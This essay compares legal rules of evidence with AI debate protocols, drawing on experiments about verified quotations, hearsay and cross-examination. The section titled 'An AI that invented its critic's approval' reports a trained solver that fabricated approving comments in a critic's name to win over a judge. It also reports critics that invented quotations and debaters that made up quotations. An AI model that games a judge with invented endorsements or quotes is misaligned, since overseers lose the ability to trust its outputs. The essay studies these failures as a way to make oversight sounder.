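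Verified quotations were available in both debate and consultancy, so they cannot by themselves explain why debate did better. Consultants actually quoted more, using 402 of the 500 characters of quotation available per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together. By the end, consultants had revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to rely on quotations because judges had little other reason to believe their claims. In a debate, even a claim without a quotation gains some credibility if a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. If this is right, authentication and opposition partly serve the same purpose, since both give judges a reason to believe claims about a story they cannot read.

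The experiment also included GPT-4 as a debater and consultant. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, a difference well within chance. In debate, GPT-4 used only 127 of the 500 characters of quotation allowed per round, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. Verified quotations help little if debaters choose the wrong passages or repeat ones they have already quoted.

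### AI debaters with the quotation tool

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 candidates for each argument. A model that could not see the story then picked the candidate most likely to persuade a judge. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote at the same time, aiming for about 100 words. The questions again came from QuALITY, and each had two answer choices.

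| Judge | Unaided | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story reached about 92%, so debate made up for most of the judge's disadvantage. The human figures come from 953 judgments that 21 people made of debates and consultancies. The unaided human figure came from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the gain from 60% to 88% is approximate.

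The tool seems to have affected the debaters too. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters made up more quotations. In every model family that Khan and colleagues tested, picking the most persuasive of several candidate arguments, or revising an argument after criticism, increased the average number of verified quotations. More persuasive arguments contained more verified quotations here because the judge had instructions to trust only verified passages. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

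The models in both experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, are several generations old, so these accuracies should not be taken as estimates for current models. The comparisons between conditions are more likely to hold up, though stronger debaters may find ways to mislead that these models missed.

### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running the experiment in three versions, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. Debaters could use only arguments in the first version, only quotations in the second, and both, as usual, in the third. In both debate and consultancy, judges were least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone.

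Khan and colleagues explain that a debater defending the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotations, and that any free text gives such a debater a chance to be persuasive. They still combined free text with quotations in their main experiments because people find this more natural to read and it is closer to how people use language models.

"Quotations only" is a very strict admissibility rule, since it excludes everything the debaters say in their own words. It gave the best verdicts, which is some of the strongest evidence from any debate experiment in favor of exclusion. But Khan and colleagues report this test only for a model judge, and people may depend more on having someone explain how the passages fit together. None of the three versions let debaters quote without a check, so the test shows the value of quotations but not how much of it comes from verification. The quotations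 may also have helped the judge recall the stories, which Michael and colleagues point out are freely available online and were probably in GPT-4's training data. The model judge's unaided accuracy of 48% suggests that the questions alone did not prompt this recall, but a handful of long quotations would be more likely to.

The rule might also do worse on harder questions. Suppose one passage in the letter story mentions that the afternoon train was late, and another that the clock struck three as the niece came in. If the debater can't explain that together they give her an alibi, the judge may not see why either passage matters.

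Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only when debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Otherwise, they say, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expect other subjects to need other checks, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They also note that a capable model may know things it cannot easily cite.

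### Verification beyond a single text

Khan and colleagues modelled their tool on one from a 2023 progress update by Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic, who used reinforcement learning to train debaters in a single-turn debate without human judges. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters against copies of themselves, which Carro and colleagues report improved judges' accuracy. Another 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues extended debate to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Elasky and colleagues report that its gains over consultancy were smaller than those in experiments where the judge could not see the text. Matching quotations against a text matters less when the judge can see the whole problem.

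Real controversies fall somewhere in between, because evidence exists but is not all in one text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, giving GPT-4o debaters reference sources to cite. Some of the human judges held mainstream beliefs about the disease and others were sceptical. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

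The word "verified" has a looser meaning in some of their prompts. One version of the consultant's instructions asks it to make its points in its own words, highlight key phrases of five to ten words as evidence, and follow each phrase with the web address of its source. The corresponding instructions for AI judges treat evidence as verified if both the highlighted phrase and the address are present. The address is useful to anyone willing to look up the source, but its presence doesn't show that the source supports the phrase. A program could not check that support by comparing strings, because the phrases need not be quotations.

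In the mathematics debates run by Kenton and colleagues, nobody had a search engine to check citations. The researchers therefore told the judge to fail any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, and warned that the solver might cite results that do not exist.

### Quotations out of context

A quotation can pass every check described so far and still mislead. Suppose the niece had promised to watch the desk while her aunt was out. After the letter disappears, she apologises for having been elsewhere by saying, "I wish I could say I was in the study." The debater who blames her quotes only "I was in the study". The tool finds those words in the story and marks them as verified, so the niece appears to have admitted being at the scene. Because of the mark, the judge may trust the misleading quotation more than a plain assertion.

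Some features of these protocols make such cuts more likely. A limit of 250 characters of quotation per turn gives even an honest debater a reason to trim, and here trimming shortens the quotation from 37 characters to 18. The software of Khan and colleagues could also cut a quotation short when it trimmed an argument that exceeded the word limit. It then closed the quotation tag at the cut so that the tool could still verify the remaining text, and it added a notice that it had shortened the argument.

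If a debater cuts a quotation misleadingly, the opponent can quote the whole sentence. The tool verifies that quotation too, and the judge can see that it contains the shorter one. This correction is much easier than most because the judge can check it without knowing anything else about the story. But the opponent needs a turn to make it. In Khan and colleagues' debates, both sides wrote the third and last round simultaneously, so a misleading cut in that round would have gone unanswered. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge could stop at any time, and did so after a single round in 25% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

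Courts deal with this through Rule 106, the rule of completeness. If one party introduces all or part of a statement, the other party may require them to introduce any other part, or any other statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". The niece's lawyer could insist that the jury hear the full sentence before the shortened version makes an impression, without waiting for her own turn to present evidence. A 2023 amendment extended the rule to unrecorded oral statements and allowed the missing part to come in even if it would otherwise be inadmissible hearsay.

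Rule 106 adds information instead of removing it, so it fits well with the case for hearing everything. A debate could copy it in at least two ways. The tool could extend every quotation to the full sentence, or show the judge the sentences on either side. This would expose the niece's supposed admission without anyone judging whether the cut was unfair. Or the protocol could let the opponent attach a missing passage to the quotation without using its own allowance. Neither experiment tested either version.

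Automatically extending a quotation doesn't help when the passage that corrects it is far away. Suppose the cook says, "I saw the gardener at the desk," and thirty pages later admits that she made it up. The first quotation is already a complete sentence, and the text around it doesn't show that it is false. Only someone who has read the rest of the story knows that it needs completing, so the opponent's right to add a passage would be more useful here. That right would need limits, or a debater could bury every damaging quotation under pages of supposed context. Rule 106 relies on the courtroom judge's sense of fairness to set those limits, and a debate would need a gatekeeper with similar discretion.

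The National Speech & Debate Association, which sets the rules for much of American school debating, prohibits distortion, meaning adding or deleting words (such as "not") so that the author's conclusion changes significantly. It also prohibits clipping, where a debater claims to have read out a marked passage in full but skipped parts of it. Another rule covers "straw arguments", positions that an author describes only to reject them and that a debater then presents as the author's own. Debaters must be able to produce the original source when asked, and a serious violation can lose them the round.

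The quotation tool would catch a "not" dropped from the middle of a quoted passage, but it would not catch the straw argument, in which a debater quotes a view that the speaker states only to reject. If the inspector says, "The obvious theory is that the niece took it, and the obvious theory is wrong," the tool would verify the quotation "the niece took it."

Rule 106 corrects a misleading quotation by having it completed for the judge. The debating rules instead use the threat of losing the round to discourage debaters from making misleading cuts. A penalty during training could deter AI debaters in the same way, but every quotation leaves something out, so a person or an automated system would have to decide which cuts change the meaning enough to be penalized.

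Even complete quotations can mislead through selection and arrangement. A debater might quote "The niece left the drawing room at three" and then "By a quarter past, the letter was gone". Both sentences are genuine and complete. Together they suggest that the niece took the letter, but nothing in the story connects the two events. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of inference in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using rumours about news events. They gave 14 language models truthful fragments, selected and arranged to suggest claims that the fragments did not establish, and 12 of the models accepted such claims more than 65% of the time. The models had no opposing debater to point out the gap, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate. But the result suggests that a model judge that trusts verified quotations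 can easily come to trust conclusions that nobody has verified.

### What verified quotations cannot supply

Both research teams reviewed the human judges' wrong verdicts and recorded their causes. The table shows the causes most relevant to evidence, as percentages of the wrong verdicts in each condition. A verdict could have several causes. The conditions with human experts come from Michael and colleagues, and those with AI experts come from Khan and colleagues.

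| Cause of the wrong verdict | Human consultants | Human debaters | AI consultants | AI debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Honest side used the available evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked or misread something important | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Quotations could hardly show the correct answer | – | – | 5% | 26% |
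| Correct answer was only implicit in the text | 8% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

The figures for human experts rest on only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition, so small differences between them mean little.

Withheld evidence was the main problem in consultancy. A dishonest consultant could quote genuine passages that fitted the wrong answer and leave out the ones that refuted it. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but if the consultant produced none, the judge could not tell whether it did not exist or the consultant was hiding it. Verifying quotations doesn't solve this, because every quotation the judge sees is genuine. A rule of completeness doesn't help either, because nobody else who has read the story is there to invoke it.

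In a debate, an opponent can supply evidence that the other side leaves out. If the honest debater fails to do so, the omission counts as that debater's mistake. This partly explains why poor use of evidence contributed to 13% of wrong verdicts with AI consultants but 67% with AI debaters. Khan and colleagues found that judges chose wrongly less often in debates (12%) than in consultancies (22%). Poor use of evidence by the honest side therefore contributed to a wrong verdict in about 8% of all debates, while withheld evidence did so in about 16% of all consultancies.

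The honest AI debaters often overlooked a passage that would have proved their answer or refuted an opponent's claim. They also repeated old quotations instead of introducing new ones. An admissibility rule can prevent repetition fairly easily, because the tool can reject a quotation it has already verified, but it cannot find passages that the debaters overlooked. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. Better debaters should choose better passages, but Michael and colleagues add that dishonest debaters will improve too, so only further experiments can show which side gains more.

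Some answers are hard to prove with any quotation. Suppose the case against the gardener depends on nobody having seen him between lunch and four o'clock. If the story simply never mentions him during those hours, a debater has no passage to quote. A more capable tool might confirm that the word "gardener" does not occur between two points in the text, but he may appear there as "Tom" or "a man with a wheelbarrow". Similar problems arise when the answer depends on a character's tone or on many small details spread across the story.

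Michael and colleagues raise the related worry that an expert may be unable to justify knowledge gained from thousands of cases with a short list of citations. Their debaters could settle most questions by revealing a few per cent of the story, but a doctor may recognise a disease without being able to say which signs they relied on. A debate that admitted only verified quotations would favour whichever answer was easier to support with quotations. The debater who blames the niece could quote a clear sentence about her key to the desk, while the debater who blames the gardener might have to reconstruct the afternoon hour by hour, mostly in their own words.

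## Hearsay and claims whose source cannot be questioned

A verified quotation can show that the cook in the letter story said certain words, but not that they are true. A court may keep her words from the jury even if nobody doubts she said them, because the person who supposedly knows the facts is not there to answer questions.

### The hearsay rule

Rule 801(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay by two conditions. First, the person who made the statement (the declarant) did not make it while testifying at the current trial or hearing. Second, a party offers it "to prove the truth of the matter asserted in the statement". Rule 802 makes hearsay inadmissible unless a statute or another rule allows it.

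The second condition depends on how a party uses the words. Suppose the cook testifies that the stable boy shouted, "The gardener is burning paper!" The shout is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that the gardener burned paper, but not if the lawyer offers it only to explain why the cook ran outside, because she would have run whether or not the boy was right.

Someone who describes an event may have seen it badly, remembered it wrongly, put it unclearly or lied about it. Cross-examination can expose all these problems. The gardener's lawyer could ask the stable boy how far away he was standing, whether he might have seen leaves instead of paper, and whether he had a grudge against the gardener, but the cook can't answer these questions for him.

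Hearsay usually carries some information. Suppose an eyewitness would say "the niece took it" with probability 0.8 if she did and 0.1 if she didn't. A judge who starts at 50% and hears this directly should become 89% confident that the niece is guilty. Now suppose the judge hears only from the cook, who would report that the eyewitness said this with probability 0.8 if the eyewitness did and 0.3 if not. The probability of the cook's report is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 if the niece is guilty and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35 if she is innocent, so the judge should be only 67% confident. A judge who treats the cook's report as the eyewitness's own testimony would be overconfident, at 89%.

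### Why some hearsay is admissible

The federal rules contain more than two dozen exceptions to the hearsay rule. Most cover situations where the jury has some reason other than cross-examination to believe the person who made the statement.

One exception to the hearsay rule covers excited utterances, which are statements about a startling event that someone makes while still under the stress of it. The usual reasoning is that a frightened person has no time to invent a story, though fright can also make people see things wrongly. Another exception covers records that an organisation keeps as a regular practice, such as a delivery book. The organisation relies on these records, so it has a reason to keep them accurate. A third covers statements strongly against the declarant's interest, on the theory that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they are true. This exception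 applies only if the declarant is unavailable to testify.

If one hearsay statement contains another, Rule 805 requires an exception for each. Suppose the housekeeper's delivery book records that the postman said he had brought the letter at noon. The exception for regular records covers what the housekeeper wrote, but the postman doesn't work for the household, so his statement needs its own exception.

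### The cook's rumour

The debater who blames the niece might quote the cook as saying, "They do say she had that letter in her glove." The quotation tool finds the words in the story and marks them as verified. The quotation is authentic, but it is hearsay if the debater uses it to prove that the niece had the letter. None of the exceptions above applies, because nobody knows who started the rumour or how that person could have known.

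A sensible hearsay rule for this debate would cover only what characters say. Applying the legal definition literally would exclude nearly everything, since every sentence of the story comes from outside the debate. But the narrator of a story normally has the authority to settle what is true in it, which a character lacks. If the narrator writes that the niece put the letter in her glove, then she did, unless the story gives readers a reason to distrust the narrator.

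Even that rule would probably exclude too much. Detective stories reveal much through conversation, and no debater can call a character to testify. In court, excluding the cook's report gives the lawyer a reason to find the stable boy and bring him in. A debater can at most look for a passage where the narrator describes the event directly. A milder rule could therefore admit a character's claim only when the story contains no such passage.

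A better option might be to add the speaker to the verification mark, so that the judge reads "verified: the cook, repeating a rumour". The judge then keeps any information in the rumour and can see how far removed it is from an eyewitness. The opponent can then quote a passage showing that the cook was away that day. Excluding hearsay would be easier to justify if experiments showed that judges ignore the label.

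### Hearsay in other AI debates

Debates about the real world contain several kinds of claim that resemble hearsay. For example, a debater who says "Experts agree that the drug is safe" is reporting the opinions of unnamed people. The opponent can ask which experts, but even if the debater names some, the judge cannot question them.

A citation that the judge cannot open has a similar problem. In the COVID-19 debates run by Rahman and colleagues, judges had to rely on what the debaters told them about the sources, so a web address made a claim look checkable even though the judges could not check it.

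Other claims come from a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Such a claim isn't strictly hearsay, because the debater is present and can answer questions. But the debater may be unable to say where it learned the fact, and nobody can question the original author. Rule 602 normally limits witnesses to what they personally know, while Rule 703 lets experts base opinions on other people's statements if experts in their field reasonably do so. A debater is more like an expert, except that a court can examine an expert's qualifications and sources.

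Debaters may also report another AI's output, for example that a second model checked a proof and found no mistake. This kind of hearsay is easier to fix than the cook's report, because a developer can run the second model again and show the judge its output.

### An AI that invented its critic's approval

Kenton and colleagues saw a version of this problem in the August 2026 training study in which adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer. They used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they did not train. On its own, the judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems, which resembled those of a well-known American high-school competition. The solver started out slightly worse than the judge but soon overtook it.

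Both players reasoned in private before writing the text that the judge saw. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepted, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejected. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepted, and FN is the number of right answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. This measure is more useful than accuracy here, because a judge that approves almost everything will usually be right if most of the solver's answers are right.

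When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. The comparison run, which rewarded the solver for matching the answer key, peaked at 77.3% accuracy. Adding a critic gained two points, which closed about 45% of the gap to that run.

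The solver that trained alone learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch if letter 8 has already been typed. The solver answered 128, which counts the ways that some of the first seven letters could remain but assumes that letter 9 always comes next. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may arrive later or may already be typed. The solver added comments in the critic's name, including "Bob can't find flaws", although the run had no critic, and the judge accepted the wrong answer.

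These invented comments are worse than ordinary hearsay, since the absent speaker never said anything. With a real critic and the standard judge, the solver did not invent such comments late in training. An invented endorsement is probably less useful when the judge can read the critic's actual view, but Kenton and colleagues do not claim to fully understand why debate helped.

They also tested a weaker judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the solver's text, and the judge often accepted them even though it had access to that text. Letting the solver reply to the critic kept the judge reliable for longer and brought the solver's accuracy close to its level with the standard judge and no reply.

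Instructions alone may not be enough to enforce a rule. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on persuading the judge that the solver was wrong. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded. A debater told not to use hearsay might similarly learn to ignore the instruction if hearsay helped it win.

The results come from three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with the answer key. The statistical comparison treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates how certain the two-point gain is. All the problems were in mathematics, where the solver can write out its reasoning for the judge to check.

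### Requiring proof instead of a citation

The judge in these experiments had to fail any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without a complete proof of that result. Standard definitions and facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree needed no proof, and the judge decided which other results were too advanced to use without one.

This rule addresses the same concern as the hearsay rule, but a solver could lose the debate over one unproved citation, whereas a court that excludes hearsay lets the party continue with its other evidence. The judge also still read the citation, because nobody removed it first. The rule covered only the solver's text, although the critic could invent a theorem too.

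The rule makes sense because a proof gives the judge something to check. If the solver only cites a theorem and the critic objects that it doesn't exist, the judge has two unsupported claims and no way to choose between them.

But this rule may put an honest solver at a serious disadvantage. Suppose it correctly reduces a problem to Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two positive whole numbers raised to the same power above 2 never add up to another whole number raised to that power. Mathematicians accept this theorem, but Andrew Wiles's proof is more than a hundred pages long, so the solver would have to find another route or lose with the right answer. The standard solver prompt did not mention the rule, so the solver could learn of it only through its rewards.

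The rule on outside results also conflicts somewhat with the judge's instruction that the winner depends on whether the final answer is correct. A judge that rejects a correct answer because of an unproved citation follows the rule, but its decision counts as a mistake in the MCC. Kenton and colleagues gave the rule to the judge with and without a critic but did not test removing it, so their results do not show whether it helped.

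Excluding claims whose source cannot be questioned probably does little harm in debates about competition problems, since these are meant to have short solutions. It would do much more harm in medicine or history, where nobody can prove from first principles that a drug works or that a battle took place. In mathematics, a developer could reduce the harm by admitting theorems from a library of computer-checked proofs.

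### Cross-examining an earlier copy of the opponent

A debate can give the debaters a better way to question each other instead of excluding claims that nobody can question. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe such a method, which they developed at OpenAI in late 2019. People played the debaters, and most of the questions were short but confusing physics problems. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

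In early debates, dishonest debaters avoided questions and changed the subject. The researchers then made the debaters break arguments into small claims and argue about one at a time. This exposed another problem, equivocation, in which a debater uses the same words with different meanings at different points. The judge can't punish every ambiguous claim, because honest debaters also have to describe complicated things in very few words.

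Cross-examination works as follows.

1. A debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the opponent answers, also in at most 200 characters. The copy is in the state the opponent was in just after writing the original text, so it knows nothing about the later debate.
3. The debater can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and choose which answer to show the judge.
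4. The debater quotes the question and answer in place of an ordinary argument. The judge doesn't have to read the rest.

In one physics debate, the dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its volume below the waterline increases, so water spills out. The argument sounds reasonable because "the iceberg" can mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it.

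The honest debater asks an earlier copy whether the displacement includes the air, because either answer defeats the argument. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater can point out that more ice below the waterline doesn't make the tub overflow unless the total displacement increases. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater can reply that the air escapes instead of sinking.

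Questioning the current opponent would work less well, because by then the opponent knows which part of the argument is under attack and can choose whichever meaning protects it. The earlier copy has to answer without knowing this. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can quote the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues hoped that if a copy refused to answer or rejected both meanings, the honest debater could rephrase the question and, if the evasion continued, quote it to the judge.

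The same approach could work in the letter debate. Suppose one debater says that the niece "was at the desk" before the letter disappeared. An earlier copy of that debater would have to say whether the claim refers to that afternoon or to some point during the week.

In theory, cross-examination raises the power of optimal debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP is believed to be larger than PSPACE. The practical evidence is much weaker. Barnes and colleagues say the method seemed to help but give no success rate. They also could not copy their human debaters, so they described two substitutes. One was to return to an earlier point in the debate and make the debater commit to an answer. The other, which they had not tested, used teams of two, with a partner who had not seen the later debate giving a second answer.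 An AI debater is much easier to copy, since a developer can run the same model on only the earlier part of the transcript.

Letting debaters choose from several answers creates a risk for honest debaters. If an honest debater words an answer badly 5% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one bad answer about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Showing the judge all ten answers, or a count of how many agreed, would reduce this risk but take more of the judge's time. Among other concerns, Barnes and colleagues worried that training might become unstable because a debater benefits from being predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent's.

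The copy's answers come from outside the main debate, so they may look like hearsay. But under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it, and a debater can hardly complain that it had no chance to question itself. However, cross-examining a copy cannot test sources outside the debate, because the copy can explain what the debater meant by "experts agree" but cannot answer questions for the experts.

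### Approved sources

A list of approved sources would work somewhat like an exception to the hearsay rule. The judge could rely on a medical journal without questioning its authors because someone had already decided the journal was trustworthy. In court, Rule 803(18) makes a similar exception for learned treatises. A lawyer may read a passage from a reliable textbook or journal to the jury, but only if an expert witness relies on it or is asked about it. The jury hears the passage but does not receive it as an exhibit, so it has to consider the passage alongside the expert's explanation.

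Rahman and colleagues gave debaters and consultants a fixed pool of sources for each of 121 claims about COVID-19. They collected search results and deliberately included misinformation for the side defending the wrong answer.

| Judges' beliefs about COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

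Each protocol had 448 sessions. The final difference of 15.2 points among mainstream judges was statistically significant, while the 4.7-point difference among sceptical judges was not. In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of those judges still had the right answer at the end. This shows how persuasive one-sided advice with uncheckable citations can be, but not how much of the effect came from the citations.

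The comparison also favours debate somewhat, because the researchers chose 51 of the 68 consultancy participants to judge the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully. Both protocols used the same mixture of good and bad sources, so the results are little evidence of what an approved list would do.

The pool also shows why an approved list would need to cover the passages themselves, not just the addresses of the pages they came from. The researchers took short excerpts from search results and had GPT-4o expand them into longer passages. A debater then summarised a passage for the judge and gave the original page's address. The information could therefore change in the excerpt, in GPT-4o's expansion or in the debater's summary, though the researchers say they took care to keep the expansions accurate.

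The side with the wrong answer in these debates depended on misinformation, so a strict list of admissible sources might have left it with almost nothing to cite. The judge could then have guessed the answer from which side had citations. Accuracy would probably have risen, but only because whoever wrote the list had already settled the question. Where good sources disagree, a list would be less decisive and the debate more useful. A list also needs a way to admit new work, or it will favour whichever answer was accepted when someone last updated it.

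### When the absent speaker is a machine

The hearsay rule generally doesn't cover a program's output, because Rule 801 defines a declarant as a person. This leaves a gap, since a program can't be cross-examined any more than an absent witness can. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker Google Earth had placed automatically at a set of coordinates was not hearsay because no person had made the statement.

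Proposed Rule 707 would instead test the program's reliability by applying Rule 702's standard for expert testimony. According to Proskauer, the output would have to help the jury, rest on enough facts and come from reliable methods that fit the case. The rule would apply, for example, to an AI report in a malpractice case concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, Proskauer reports. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' organisation, objected that the proposal could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. The Justice Department later warned of "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The law professor Andrea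 Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with the narrower phrase "computer-generated conclusions". National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) discusses the further problem that there may be no qualified expert to cross-examine about how the machine reached its result.

In May 2026, the Advisory Committee agreed to delay action while it studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, so Rule 707 may never take effect.

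If a debater reports that another model identified the gardener as the culprit, the protocol could require the debater to say which model it was, what prompt it received and how often it had found the culprit in stories with known answers. If the model had been right in 60 of 100 similar stories with two suspects, its opinion alone should move an undecided judge to about 60% confidence that the gardener did it. The gatekeeper could also run the model again with a question from the opponent, which a court cannot do with an absent witness.

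## Weighing probative value against prejudice

Suppose the narrator of the letter story mentions that the employer who dismissed the gardener also prosecuted him, and that a court convicted him of theft. A debater can quote this passage word for word, and the narrator vouches for it, so it satisfies the rules on authentication and hearsay. But the judge may still give it too much weight. Courts apply a balancing test to evidence like this.

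### Rule 403

Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers substantially outweigh its probative value. These are unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasting time and needlessly presenting cumulative evidence, which repeats what other evidence already shows. The 2010 version of the rule used "dangers" only for the first three and "considerations" for the rest. The drafters who reworded the rules in 2011 intended no change in results, but the older grouping is still useful because it separates problems that can lead a jury to the wrong conclusion from those that mainly waste time.

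Most of these have a counterpart in the letter debate. The conviction may make the judge dislike the gardener, or overestimate how often thieves steal again. If the debaters spend two rounds on whether he committed the old theft, the judge may lose track of who took the letter. A fifth quotation about his muddy boots uses up space and adds nothing.

Rule 403 lets a court exclude evidence only if its danger substantially outweighs its value, so the court admits an item whose danger is only slightly greater than its value. Rule 609, which covers the use of past convictions to attack a witness's honesty, varies the test by witness. For serious crimes, it applies Rule 403 to most witnesses but sets a stricter test for admitting the convictions of a defendant who testifies. A proposed amendment would make that test stricter still.

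| Test | If the danger is slightly greater | If the value is slightly greater |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 403 | Admit | Admit |
| Rule 609 for defendants, now | Exclude | Admit |
| Rule 609 for defendants, as proposed | Exclude | Exclude |

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) proposed the change because many courts had misapplied the current test by admitting convictions that resembled the crime charged or were otherwise inflammatory. In September, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) recommended that the Judicial Conference approve the amendment and send it to the Supreme Court, so it is not yet law.

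The reason for this tilt doesn't carry over to AI debate. According to a draft committee note quoted by the trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026), Congress gave defendants extra protection to avoid infringing on their right to testify. A character in a story has no such right. But any gatekeeper that weighs probative value against prejudice case by case could make the same mistakes the courts have made.

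Fixed rules leave less room for such mistakes. Rule 404, which limits character evidence, applies to the gardener's conviction even if a court would think the balance favoured admitting it. A lawyer may still offer the conviction for a purpose other than showing his character. If the gardener opened the earlier desk with a pruning knife, and someone opened this one the same way, the conviction might help to identify the culprit. The court would then apply Rule 403. Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, argues that fixed rules of this kind set in advance the decision that balancing would usually produce.

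When a court weighs probative value against prejudice, it also considers whether other evidence could prove the same point. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a man was on trial for possessing a gun as a convicted felon. He offered to admit the conviction, but the prosecutor wanted the jury to hear that it was for a serious assault. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should have excluded this detail, since the admission proved the same thing with less prejudice. A commentary from Temple Law calls the Court's method "essentially a mathematical analysis". In the letter debate, a passage in which the gardener repairs a lock might show, without calling him a thief, that he could open the desk.

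### Probative value and prejudice as ratios

Lempert measures probative value with the likelihood ratio:

R = P(E | G) / P(E | not G)

Here G means that the gardener took the letter, and E means that he has an old conviction for theft. Suppose 15% of guilty suspects in stories like this one have such a conviction, compared with 10% of innocent suspects. Then R is 1.5, so a rational judge who learns of the conviction multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5.

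An item with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change the judge's belief at all. Lempert imagines a conservative town where one voter in ten supports the liberal candidate, and the jury learns that the defendant is one of those supporters. If liberals are no more likely than anyone else to commit the crime, the ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1, but the information may still anger the jury.

Likelihood ratios are now a common measure of relevance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. But scholars still disagree about how well probability theory describes legal proof, and ten of them debate the question in *Bayes Wars Redivivus* (Park, Tillers and colleagues, 2010). Lempert used the likelihood-ratio model to clarify what the rules of evidence are for. He did not want jurors to do the calculations.

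Let R′ be the ratio that the judge's reaction implies. Prejudice, in a broad sense, is the gap between R′ and R. A judge who believes that only 2.5% of innocent suspects have old convictions will treat the gardener's conviction as having a ratio of 15/2.5 = 6, four times the true ratio.

People can also estimate the wrong ratio. Lempert's example is a defendant who pleads guilty and later withdraws the plea. Jurors should compare how often guilty and innocent people plead guilty and then withdraw the plea, but they may compare only how often each group pleads guilty. The correct ratio is probably much closer to 1. Similarly, if the gardener confesses and takes it back the next morning, the judge may give the confession as much weight as if the gardener had stood by it.

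### When exclusion helps the judge

Suppose the odds that the gardener took the letter stand at 1:2, a probability of 33%. The conviction should raise the odds to 1.5:2, or 43%. The judge's expected score is

0.43 × log₂(p) + 0.57 × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the judge gives to the gardener's guilt. Michael and colleagues used the same logarithmic score in their human debates, with a charge for prolonging the debate. Scores closer to zero are better.

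| What the judge does with the conviction | Probability that the gardener did it | Expected score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the ratio as 1.5, its true value | 43% | −0.99 |
| Treats the ratio as 2 | 50% | −1.00 |
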